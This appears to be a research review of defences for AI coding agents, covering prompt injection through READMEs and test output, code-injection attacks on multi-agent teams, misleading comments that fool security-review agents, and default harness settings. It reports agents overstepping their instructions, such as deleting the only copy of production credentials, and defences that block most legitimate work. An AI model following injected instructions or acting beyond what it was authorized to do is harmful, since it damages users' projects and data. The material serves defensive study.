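CapScope and the shared policy both fit their limits to the task before the agents read the injection, and the agents completed 68 repairs under each, but CapScope let through far fewer attacks. With the injection in the README, attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 runs under the shared policy and in none under CapScope. The fixed rules made almost no difference because they didn't list any of the attacker's actions.

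CapScope more than doubled the average run time. Five runs reached the 900-second limit, and the median was lower than the average, at 208 seconds. Agents attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and in 27 of those they tried it repeatedly, which added model calls. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a user could prevent the repeated attempts by rejecting the first request. They didn't test this, and an unattended run would have no user to reject it.

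CapScope resolves links in file paths before checking them. Commey's object-bound confinement, which checks the actual file or program behind a name, extends the same idea to human approvals. Suppose a reviewer lets an agent read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless certificate, and the agent then points the link at a password file. The approval no longer applies, because it covered the certificate and not the name. Two of the 74 attacks in Commey's tests succeeded. The attacks were scripts with no live agent, so this result measures how well the confinement blocks attacks, not how often an injection would mislead a model. The design added little delay. A request that did no work took about 4 ms, and the programs measured took 8.5 to 18.4 ms longer than without the design.

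### AgentDyn: low attack success and refused work

A defence can score well on security by refusing too much. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo benchmark does not reveal this problem because an agent can plan most of its tasks in advance. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. AgentDojo also rarely includes useful instructions from third parties, so a defence loses little by ignoring them all.

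AgentDyn tests the opposite conditions. It has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and combines them with injections to make 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. For example, a failed push to a repository may return a message telling the agent to pull the latest changes first. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

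CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the 12 models tested, even without an attack. Its attack success rate was also zero, but an agent that did nothing would have had the same scores. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to complete tasks to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't add steps that the agent discovers later.

Progent completed some tasks, but far fewer than an agent with no defence. The GitHub tasks are the closest to software work, although they involve managing repositories more than writing code. One agent was running in each test:

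| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, Progent | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 15% | 18.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 25% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 25% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70% | 40% | 17.2% | 0.6% |

The utility figures are for runs without an attack and cover only 20 tasks per model, so each task counts for five percentage points. Even so, the losses are too large and consistent to be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent blocked about two thirds of the work that would otherwise have succeeded, even though attacks rarely succeeded without it.

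That comparison may understate the defence's usefulness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their standard attacks are weak against recent models. Their adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.9% to 3.0% across all of AgentDyn, and a persistent attacker could try more than once. The benchmark is better evidence of lost utility than of how much protection a recent model needs.

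CaMeL achieved perfect security on AgentDyn's tasks, but it also refused all legitimate work. This doesn't mean that CaMeL would fail at every programming job, because AgentDyn contains only tasks that are difficult for a fixed plan. A planner could write the program for "build the package and upload it to this server" in advance.

The comparison also includes DRIFT, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, who may therefore have had reason to favour it. DRIFT combines an initial plan with a model that can approve departures from it. With GPT-4o and no attack, DRIFT completed 30% of all AgentDyn tasks, compared with 53% for the undefended agent and 7% for Progent.

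### Plans that change after reading code

Software work often resembles AgentDyn more than AgentDojo. An agent asked to repair a failing test may have to read the error before it can choose which file to edit, and the error may come from a missing package or a change in another module.

CaMeL could handle some of this with a general program that reads the error, asks the second model for a patch, applies it and reruns the tests. But every patch based on the project's code would be labeled as untrusted. Prohibiting writes of untrusted data to source files would block nearly all repairs, while allowing them would let an injection influence the patch. CaMeL could still control where the patch goes and what else the agent does, but tests and code review would have to catch any flaw in the patch itself.

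In CaMeL's defence, a request such as "do what the email says" lets the sender choose the agent's actions, so CaMeL is meant to refuse it if the sender may be hostile. Refusing is reasonable for payments, but less so when a developer wants an agent to follow the project's own build instructions. The developer trusts only some of those instructions, and someone has to specify which ones.

Progent can change its limits during a task. According to Li and colleagues, it had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until almost all the useful tools were blocked. Progent can expand a policy that is too narrow if a person approves the change or a setting allows it, but this would help only if the policy model generated a request for the missing tool.

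CapScope fixes only the outer limit, so agents can change their plan as often as they like within it. This worked well in the small repairs. Of the seven failures, two happened because the initial prediction left out a necessary write permission. In two more, the agent running the tests proposed the right edit, but the orchestrator didn't pass it to the agent that could make it. The other three runs had passing tests but ran out of time.

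Bouras and colleagues propose asking the user for approval when an agent lacks a capability it needs, but they turned this step off for their experiment. They also say that large refactors and dependency changes may need more approvals. A file list usually shows where a small bug might be, but it is much less helpful for predicting what a change of framework will affect.

### Shell commands with broad effects

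A check on tool calls works best when each tool does one predictable thing. An upload tool with a server argument is easy to control, but a shell command is harder because it can start any program and pass it any text.

Like Claude Code, CapScope checks each part of a compound command separately, but it can't monitor what an approved command does once it starts. In the signing-key example, code in the attacker's test file could write the new key directly. The agent running the tests has no write capability, but the test process may have the user's full access to the files. CaMeL would have the same problem with `build_package` in the upload example, since a build script could upload the package somewhere else.

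Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this and say CapScope needs a process sandbox underneath it. They also warn that the harness allows commands such as `grep` that can read outside an agent's permitted folders, so CapScope doesn't keep files confidential. Progent has a related weakness in coding harnesses. Its simplest installation routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, which can't check built-in tools that bypass it. Developers can check those tools too by adding Progent to the harness's own code.

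Commey's design comes closest to closing the gap because it applies the same file rules as a sandbox to every program it starts. But the sandbox also stops those programs from starting others, which many builds need to do. The three workflows that failed involved a build with a subprocess, a virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages for one project) and a Git command that commits all edited files at once. Commey says that allowing subprocesses safely requires a guarantee that they all end when the request does, which Linux control groups could provide but the macOS prototype doesn't include.

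In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its action as Scala code, and the compiler checks all of it before any of it runs. With an optional feature called capture checking, the code can use only the files, connections and tools that the surrounding program makes available. If one line fails the check, none of the code runs, so a rejected action can't leave a job half done.

LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, about the same as an ordinary agent. The benchmark doesn't measure resistance to injection, and the result doesn't show that the method would work for a large software project. The method also needs tools with narrow functions, because a tool that accepts any shell command would presumably let a misled agent do serious damage again.

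### Grants passed among several agents

The three attacks that succeeded against CapScope all came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still get through. A subagent may receive a broader capability than it needs, such as permission to write to a whole folder when its job involves only one file. An injection may also influence the task the orchestrator writes for a subagent, so that the subagent receives the capability the attacker wants.

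CapScope allows the second because an orchestrator can grant rights it can't use itself. A read-only orchestrator must be able to give the repair agent write access, or the team couldn't finish. This departs from the stricter rule that a subagent may have only rights its parent has. The ceiling still limits the damage, but below it the design relies on the orchestrator's judgment. If the agent that runs the tests reports the false key change as a finding, a misled orchestrator could ask the repair agent to make the edit. None of the 15 attacks through test output succeeded under CapScope, but 15 attacks are too few to rule this out.

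Bouras and colleagues reply that an attack can't use any permission above the ceiling, and that no check at the moment of action can correct a permission that the policy granted on purpose. The quality of the initial prediction is therefore important, because a ceiling that allows writing anywhere in the project would leave much more to the orchestrator than one limited to a single file.

Permissions can also last too long. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs access to a project's serialization code for one part of a task and could misuse it later. Its design, PORTICO, grants the access only for that part. The agent can request only the kinds of access that the task's contract declares in advance. In a team, short-lived subagents offer some of the same protection, since a subagent's rights end with its session. An orchestrator that works through the whole task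 would benefit more from having rights removed as it goes.

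## Agents that review other agents' code

CapScope and similar designs limit where a repair agent can write, but they leave flaws in the code itself to tests and code review, which other agents often carry out in multi-agent coding frameworks. A reviewing agent can judge what a change would do, so it may catch a harmful edit to a file the coder was allowed to edit. But the reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker may be able to manipulate it through the text it reads.

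### What each role receives and what it can stop

Tester agents run code, reviewer agents read it, and security-analysis agents look only for security risks. The survey *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (2026) describes several variations on these roles, including GPTLens, in which multiple auditor agents flag possible vulnerabilities and critic agents score them.

The protection depends on what a role receives, when it acts and whether the rest of the team has to obey it. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita, in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, arranged the roles as follows:

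| Role | What it receives | When it acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | The coder's code, which it runs against tests it has written | After the coder, or after the reviewer if there is one | It can return code for up to three rounds, after which the last version goes out |
| Reviewer | The coder's code, which it judges for correctness | Before the tester | It can return code for up to three rounds |
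| Security-analysis agent | The finished code, which it judges only for security | After the tester | It can mark the output as malicious |

A tester is a weak defence against hidden malicious code. A program that returns the right answers and also steals a password will pass any test that only checks the answers.

If a reviewer acts before the tester, it can reject hostile code before anything runs it. The security agent in the table acts only after the tester has run the code, so the tester still needs a sandbox.

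### Three teams under attack

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita built three teams in AutoGen: a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester. Each team attempted the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. The researchers used three models, Code Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1-mini, and averaged the results of three runs.

The threat model was an attacker who could change the coder's work after the coder had written it. The attacker inserted a function meant to send a password file to an outside server, once per problem in the single attack and every time the coder produced a new version in the continued attack. An attack counted as successful if the function was still in the final output or, in the team with a reviewer, if the reviewer approved the code in its last round.

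The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

| Team | Accuracy, no attack | Model calls, no attack | Success, single attack | Success, continued attack | Model calls, continued attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 94.7% | 164 | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 95.9% | 347 | 92.5% | 100% | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 95.3% | 529 | 1.42% | 6.71% | 1,153 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, so the extra agents didn't measurably improve the code. The reviewer stopped most of the attacks, although its prompt covered only correctness.

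Three of the 100% figures follow from the experiment's design. When the coder works alone, no later agent can remove the function. In the continued attack on the coder and tester, the attacker reinserts the function into every version, and the tester cannot withhold the output.

The tester's 92.5% mostly reflects how good the coder was. A one-time insertion survives if the code passes its first tests, because the coder then has no reason to write a new version. (The paper's text states the reverse, but the numbers fit only this reading.) GPT-4.1-mini's code usually passed the first time. Code from Code Llama and Mistral often failed and had to be rewritten, which removed the inserted function, so the same attack succeeded only 24% and 27% of the time with them.

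Averaged over the 164 problems, the coder alone made 1.0 call per problem without an attack, the coder and tester made 2.1, and the team with a reviewer made 3.2. The reviewed team needed 5.2 calls under a single attack and 7.0 under continued attack. The increase matches the number of rounds, since each refusal adds one call to the coder and one to the reviewer. One refusal raises the total from three calls to five, and a second raises it to seven.

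Seven calls equal three rounds of coder and reviewer plus one call to the tester, which suggests that the code usually went on to the tester even after the reviewer had rejected it for the third time. Under continued attack, the team still scored 95.5% for accuracy although the reviewer approved only 6.7% of the final versions, so the score must include code that the reviewer had rejected.

The 6.71% therefore measures how often the attacker got past the reviewer. A real team would still have to decide what to do with the other 93% of problems. It would deliver almost no code during the attack if it followed the reviewer's decisions, and it would deliver the malicious function if it released the last version after three rounds.

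The reviewer's success also depended heavily on the model. Under continued attack, 95% or more of the insertions got past Code Llama and Mistral when either was the reviewer.

### Adding a security agent

Bowers and colleagues then added a security-analysis agent to the team of coder and tester. This raised the total by one call per problem, to about 3.1. The reviewed team used slightly more calls than that without an attack and more than twice as many under continued attack. The new team used fewer because the security agent gives one verdict at the end and doesn't send the code back.

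The basic attack never succeeded with GPT-4.1-mini or Mistral, although Mistral, as a reviewer, had let through 95% of continued attacks. The inserted code differed slightly between the two tests, but prompting the model specifically about security probably explains much of the improvement. Code Llama still missed 63% of the attacks.

False alarms were rare with the better models. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean programs and Mistral 0.6%. Code Llama flagged 27%, so it would be useless as a gate even if it had caught the attacks.

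The protection broke down when the inserted code carried misleading comments. Four versions of this attack succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini at rates ranging from 2.4% to 71.95%. The most effective version succeeded 87% of the time against Mistral but 48% of the time against Code Llama, perhaps because Code Llama is worse at following text in general. The security agent has to read the code to judge it, so anyone who can change the code can also insert text that influences the agent. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, accepts that organizations must treat this kind of prompt injection as a major threat.

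All of these tests used small models, and two of the three were already old when the paper appeared. Each HumanEval answer is a single function, so a password-stealing function next to it is easy to spot. Malicious code should be harder to spot in real projects, which have many files and legitimate reasons to open network connections. Stronger models should be better reviewers, and more recent tests can show how much better.

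### When a member of the team is compromised

In the tests by Bowers and colleagues, the attacker changed the coder's output and the other agents were not compromised. Wang and colleagues, whose attacks on ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse appear in the first section, also made some of the agents act against the user. Of the three frameworks, MetaGPT was the most resistant to malicious users but the least resistant to compromised agents.

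MetaGPT's division of work may explain both results. A malicious request reaches only the first agent and has to get through each handover. But each phase is assigned to a fixed role, so a compromised engineer agent can put malware directly into the code.

The phase in which agents were compromised mattered more than how many were compromised. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the most damaging single phase to compromise was coding. In ChatDev it was testing, and malicious design agents achieved almost nothing. ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer agent that can change the code, so a compromised agent in that phase can add malware after the other agents have finished. Review therefore protects the user only if no untrusted agent can edit the code afterwards.

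Compromising every agent was never the most effective attack. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the agents hesitated between the user's task and the malicious one. In ChatDev, compromising both the coding and testing phases worked less well than compromising testing alone, possibly because malicious code from the coding phase triggered the testing agents' safety training.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, by Huang and co-authors, compared three ways of organizing a team of agents after inserting errors into its members' work. According to Bowers and colleagues, a hierarchy was the most resilient. Huang and co-authors also proposed an "Inspector", an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages between the others. A hierarchy may limit ordinary mistakes because a higher-level agent can correct them, but the hijacking experiments in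 AutoGen showed that a misled orchestrator can direct honest agents to run hostile code.

### Defending a team with prompts

Wang and colleagues tested a defence that consists only of written instructions to agents not to access sensitive data without authorization, copy the program into other files or add harmful code. They put these instructions in the agents' profiles to defend against a malicious user, and added them to the user's request to defend against malicious agents.

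The paper gives the reductions in attack success simply as "%", which could mean percentage points or a share of the original rate. The rejection rates settle the question. In ChatDev, the share of cases that the system rejected or that produced harmless software started at 1.7% and rose "by 72%". A relative increase would bring it only to 2.9%, which can't be reconciled with a 73% fall in successful attacks. An increase of 72 points, to about 74%, fits well. Read as percentage points, the results are:

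| Framework (several agents) | Malicious user, before and after | Malicious agents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% to about 20% | 71% to about 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% to about 5% | 84% to about 77% |
| AgentVerse | 71% to about 22% | 45% to about 3% |

The way MetaGPT passes on the task may also explain why it improved only slightly against malicious agents. If only the initial agent receives the user's request, a warning in that request may never reach the compromised engineer.

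Protecting only the design agents in MetaGPT, the testing agents in ChatDev or the coding agents in AgentVerse worked nearly as well against malicious users as protecting every agent in the framework. A company that builds on one of these frameworks could therefore start by protecting a single role, but it would need to test its own framework to find out which role to protect.

None of the study's six metrics measures the quality of legitimate software written with the defence turned on. Warnings like these could make agents refuse harmless requests, such as one for a program that needs to read personal files, and the study wouldn't detect it. The study also didn't test attacks that adapt to the defence, and adaptive attackers have beaten similar warnings in single-agent tests.

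### Stronger models and whole repositories

More recent research tests reviewing agents on real projects. In most of these studies, one agent reviews a change written by another agent or a person, so the results apply more to the reviewing role than to a complete team.

In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026), attacker agents planted memory-safety flaws in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. A single reviewer agent, which could run code, then inspected each change and had to repair any flaws it found. To test whether the review had worked, the researchers reran a working exploit on the reviewed code. Among 1,088 valid attacks, Claude Code caught 85% with Sonnet 5 and 88% with Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol caught 91%.

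These averages hide a large effect of the setting:

| Reviewer | Exploits surviving, one change written from a task description | One change, attacker had the project's real fix | Series of 50 to 199 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 13.9% | 24.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.1% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 0.0% | 5.4% | 19.4% |

The settings used different tasks, so the amount of material only partly explains the difference. In a direct comparison on 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when given only the relevant commits and 80% when given the full series. An orchestrator that requests a single review after a long session may therefore get a worse review than one that requests a review after each change.

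Detection rates also varied with how the reviewer examined the code. On attacks where the attacker had the real fix, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% when it only read the code and 94% when it ran some. Reviewers that wrote their own test inputs caught more, while running the project's existing test suite didn't help. These correlations don't establish that testing improves detection, because a reviewer that already suspects a problem is more likely to test for it. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol never looked at the planted lines in more than a third of the attacks they missed in long series.

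CyberDual doesn't measure how often the reviewers reject good code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) does, and its results are much worse. Ten recent models each reviewed 2,180 implementations of requests in real Python projects. Half were wrong, and each of those had a correct counterpart written by the same model. Seven lenient reviewers, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

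The two studies are compatible. BOBA covers functional mistakes, which require the reviewer to work out what a request required, whereas a memory flaw can reveal itself by crashing the program. CyberDual also favors suspicious reviewers, because every scored case contains an attack. Its best reviewer, GPT-6-Sol, isn't among BOBA's ten models, but related OpenAI models were the strict reviewers there, so some of its lead might come with false rejections. Evaluating a review agent requires both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate.

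A reviewer can also block a malicious change without identifying the vulnerability in it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, on 31 malicious pull requests. It blocked 24 but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16. This is dangerous in a team of agents, because the coder will fix the problem the reviewer reported and resubmit the code with the real flaw still in it. CodeRabbit found none of the seven vulnerabilities that required evidence from outside the changed files.

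The paper's own reviewer, PRGuard, splits each review into steps. One model call proposes a specific vulnerability, and another checks each of its premises against the repository. A fixed program then turns the result into a verdict, so the model that writes the explanation can't change the decision. With a DeepSeek model, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 requests and identified 22 of the vulnerabilities. It wrongly blocked 4 of 50 harmless requests, or 5 with GPT-5.5. The comparison may favour PRGuard because it originally discovered 12 of the 31 cases, although with a different model.

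Review agents are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured the share of known bugs that a single review agent found in its top five comments, across 1,000 changes from 98 open-source repositories. The share rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released about five months later. Results were up to 25.5% worse on two large company repositories, partly because fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines.

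Using several review agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting one agent to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% at 10% more cost. The tests did not measure false alarms, and most of the bugs were ordinary mistakes. Still, a developer with a fixed budget should probably improve the first reviewer before adding more.

### When a second agent is an independent check

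If M₁ means that the first reviewer misses a flaw and M₂ that the second one does, the chance that both miss it is:

P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

Two reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if it always misses the same flaws as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coder and reviewer from the same model family are close to the latter case when they have no outside specification, because they learned from similar data and the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

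In CyberDual, GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2% of all attacks, but 31% of those that Sonnet 5 had missed. Their misses were therefore far from independent even though the models come from different companies, presumably in part because some attacks are hard for every model. GPT-6-Sol was still very useful as a second reviewer, since it caught more than two thirds of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Fewer than 3% of the attacks got past all three reviewers.

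How often two models from the same company miss the same attacks depends on the task. When the attacker had the project's real fix, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 missed mostly the same attacks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In long series of commits, no two reviewers scored above 0.24, so even a second Claude model caught some attacks the first one missed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text with 150 planted errors. A review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors between them, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models.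 The study is small, and Song excluded some records of uncertain origin.

A different model can also make things worse if it has the power to rewrite. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, paired Claude Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 in Codex on 116 single-file programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and submitted the final program itself:

| Writer | Writer alone | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
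|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Its review of its own programs helped, which shows that a model can catch its own careless errors on a second look. For security, it would be safer to have a weaker reviewer report problems without changing the code.

Two different models also share a weakness if they rely on the same misleading evidence. Yang, He and colleagues found review agents that trusted false descriptions and comments in the changes they were checking. If a coding agent writes the code, the tests and a summary of both, a review model from another company may approve the change because all three repeat the same mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore treat everything that comes with a change as a claim to verify against the rest of the repository. The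 reviewer also needs enough material to do this. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts a second model's review only with evidence that the reviewer received the complete material, gave a usable answer and came from a different provider.

A reviewing agent comes closest to an independent check when it uses a different model from the coder and has evidence the coder did not supply. It should have the user's original request, read access to the unchanged code, and a separate sandbox in which to run its own tests. The coder should not be able to change the reviewer's verdict or the code after approval. A reviewer that uses the coder's model and receives only the coder's files and summary can still catch slips and obvious malware, but it is likely to miss errors caused by the coder's misunderstandings and to accept an attacker's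 text as true.

Requiring several reviewers to agree, as *The End of Code Review* recommends, reduces missed flaws but rejects at least as much good code as the strictest reviewer does alone. With BOBA's strict models, that would be at least 41% of good code. Checks from outside the models avoid some of this problem. In BOBA, a single agent working through 20 successive requests completed 51% of projects on average. It completed 59% when it received one message reporting a hidden test failure and had one chance to repair the code. Cuadron and Gupta advise sending such results directly to the subagent that did the work, because it cannot correct its mistake if the orchestrator does not pass them on.

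## Default settings and the priority given to finishing the task

A sandbox, a permission rule or a reviewing agent protects a project only if it is turned on. Critics often say that framework developers put finishing the task first and leave security to the user. This complaint could be about what developers advertise and benchmark, which controls are active in a new installation, or what agents do when a restriction interferes with a task. There is little evidence about advertising, but researchers have measured default settings and agents' behaviour.

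### What developers advertise and benchmark

The usual coding benchmarks reward only a finished task. SWE-bench, for example, gives agents real problems reported on GitHub and checks whether their code solves them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could destroy a company's production credentials while solving a problem and still get full marks. Such scoring gives developers a reason to make agents persistent but none to make them careful.

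Few benchmarks count actions that nobody asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only one paper in this category, by Qu and colleagues. It omits a second study that the same group published in May. SABER, which Wu and colleagues used to test Caper, also includes 174 tasks in which an agent causes harm by mishandling a reasonable request.

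The evidence on advertising is mostly anecdotal. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says the core promise of "vibe coding" is that people without technical skills can build production-ready applications by describing what they want. SaaStr was a customer whose database an agent had just deleted, so it is not a neutral source on the industry's marketing. Developers also measure security. Anthropic, for example, estimated the error rate of Claude Code's auto mode.

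### Ten mechanisms in 40 harnesses

Default settings are easier to check. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 coding harnesses, 27 open-source and 13 closed, as they stood on 31 August 2026. To be included, open-source projects needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars and some maintenance in the past year, while closed products needed enough official documentation to assess. The 40 do not include general toolkits such as AutoGen and CrewAI.

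The researchers labelled security-related behaviour in the harnesses' code and documentation, then grouped their 44 labels into ten mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Skips some or all confirmations | Codex never asks for approval |
| Network isolation | Blocks egress, or allows only listed domains | Codex runs commands without network access |
| Command allowlist | Runs only listed commands, or exempts them from confirmation | A policy refuses every command that is not on the list |
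| Command denylist | Blocks commands known to be dangerous | Claude Code refuses to run `rm`, which deletes files |
| MCP permissions | Limits the outside servers and tools an agent can use | Codex offers only approved tools and asks before using them |
| Prompt-injection filter | Marks, detects or removes suspicious instructions in what the agent reads | gptme, an open-source harness, checks tool results |
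| Path restriction | Limits the files an agent can read or write | Codex writes only inside the workspace |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes | Codex inspects a project without editing it |
| Audit log | Records actions and decisions for later review | Qwen Code saves a record of each session |
| Project trust | Decides whether a project's own settings, instructions and scripts take effect | Codex treats a project as untrusted |

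Sandboxes have no separate row because Zhu and colleagues classified them by the restrictions they enforce, such as limits on files or the network. None of the ten mechanisms covers the rights a subagent receives, so the survey doesn't show whether harnesses limit delegation by default.

### How Zhu and colleagues rated the harnesses

Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2) and two researchers independently rated ten mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses, 400 combinations in total. They rated each mechanism as always on, on unless the user turns it off, opt-in, absent, or unknown. The models had to cite specific lines of code or documentation for any rating other than "unknown", and a program checked that the cited lines existed. A rating became final if at least three of the five raters chose it. In the 18 cases without a majority, the two researchers and a third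 colleague reviewed the evidence and agreed on a rating.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed that a mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 combinations and was absent in 83. Whether one existed in the other 112 remained unknown. Of the 205 implementations, 109 are opt-in, 64 are on unless the user turns them off, and 32 are always on.

The two researchers agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.67 among the three models. But the 0.91 covers only the 192 combinations for which both researchers gave a definite rating. The final results contain 288 definite ratings, so for at least 96 of them, one or both researchers had initially chosen "unknown". The three models could also outvote both researchers. The totals are probably good estimates, but the rating for any one harness is less certain.

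More than half of the closed products' ratings (69 of 130) are unknown, compared with 16% for open-source harnesses (43 of 270). Zhu and colleagues couldn't determine whether any of the 13 closed products filters prompt injections. A vendor may have such a filter without documenting it, so closed products are not necessarily less secure, but customers can't verify what the products do.

Zhu and colleagues placed Claude Code in the open-source group because they could inspect an unofficial public copy of its source code. Without that copy, it would probably have had more unknowns too.

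### Which settings should be opt-in

The figure of 109 out of 205 includes auto-approve, which removes a protection, so it does not show that harnesses leave more than half of their protections off. Auto-approve is safer as an opt-in setting because users get approval prompts until they choose to skip them. In Zhu and colleagues' runtime tests, turning auto-approve on more than tripled the attack success rate.

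| Mechanism | Confirmed implementations | Opt-in | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Read-only mode | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| MCP permissions | 29 | 7 | 22 |
| Audit log | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| The other six together | 93 | 44 | 49 |

Excluding auto-approve, 83 of the 175 protective implementations (about 47%) are opt-in. Worryingly, four harnesses auto-approve by default, skipping some or all confirmations.

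Read-only mode also inflates the opt-in figure. A coding agent that couldn't edit files by default would be of little use to most customers, so it makes sense for this mode to be opt-in. If read-only mode is also excluded, 53 of 144 implementations (37%) are opt-in.

However, some protections that are on by default do little to prevent harm. An audit log can help someone investigate a deleted file but can't stop the deletion. Most of the mechanisms that directly block an attack, including network isolation and path restrictions, are in the last row of the table, where 47% of implementations are opt-in.

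These percentages also leave out protections that a harness lacks. Excluding auto-approve, there are 360 combinations of a harness and a protective mechanism, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the protection is on by default in only 92 (26%). The true share could be considerably higher because many ratings are unknown. Still, a user who keeps a harness's default settings can't assume that most of the ten mechanisms are protecting the project.

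The survey shows which settings developers chose, but not why. A developer may make a network restriction opt-in because they put convenience first, or because the feature is new and they are still testing it. It is also unclear how much each protection covers. Codex's path restriction, for instance, limits where an agent can write but lets it read most of the computer.

### Out-of-scope actions on harmless requests

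Qu and colleagues studied what agents do beyond their instructions when not under attack. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, two belong to the project, and one, `.env.old`, is the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files and still passed the test for task completion.

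The researchers call such actions overeager. Let A be the set of actions that the request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, W(a) the changes that an action a makes, R(a) what it reads, and S the places marked as sensitive. An action is overeager if:

a ∉ A and (W(a) ≠ ∅ or R(a) ∩ S ≠ ∅)

An agent is overeager if it opens a private key without permission, even if it changes nothing, but not if it only considers deleting a file.

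The benchmark contains 500 scenarios of 24 types, including excessive clean-up, gathering credentials and weakening safety checks. Each scenario has traps, which are specific out-of-scope actions that a program can detect. The researchers recorded shell commands and the harness's own tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. A run counted as overeager if it triggered at least one trap.

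They made about 7,500 runs, each with one coding agent given a task by the user. Permission checks were off, so the rates show what agents do when nothing stops them. Three models ran in all four harnesses:

| Harness | Overeager runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
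| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate at which agents overstepped their instructions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's low rates to its design, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate, which suggests that agents don't need to overstep their instructions to finish these tasks. But the researchers gave OpenHands twice as long for each run and excluded its runs that timed out.

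The rates are probably somewhat too high. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs and upheld 19 of the 25 that the program had flagged. They could see which runs it had flagged, so they might have upheld fewer in a blind review. The disputed cases came mostly from one type of scenario, which also had some of the highest rates.

### When the user states the limits

Qu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the agent what is in scope. They ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, once with an explicit statement of what the user had authorized and once without it:

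| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
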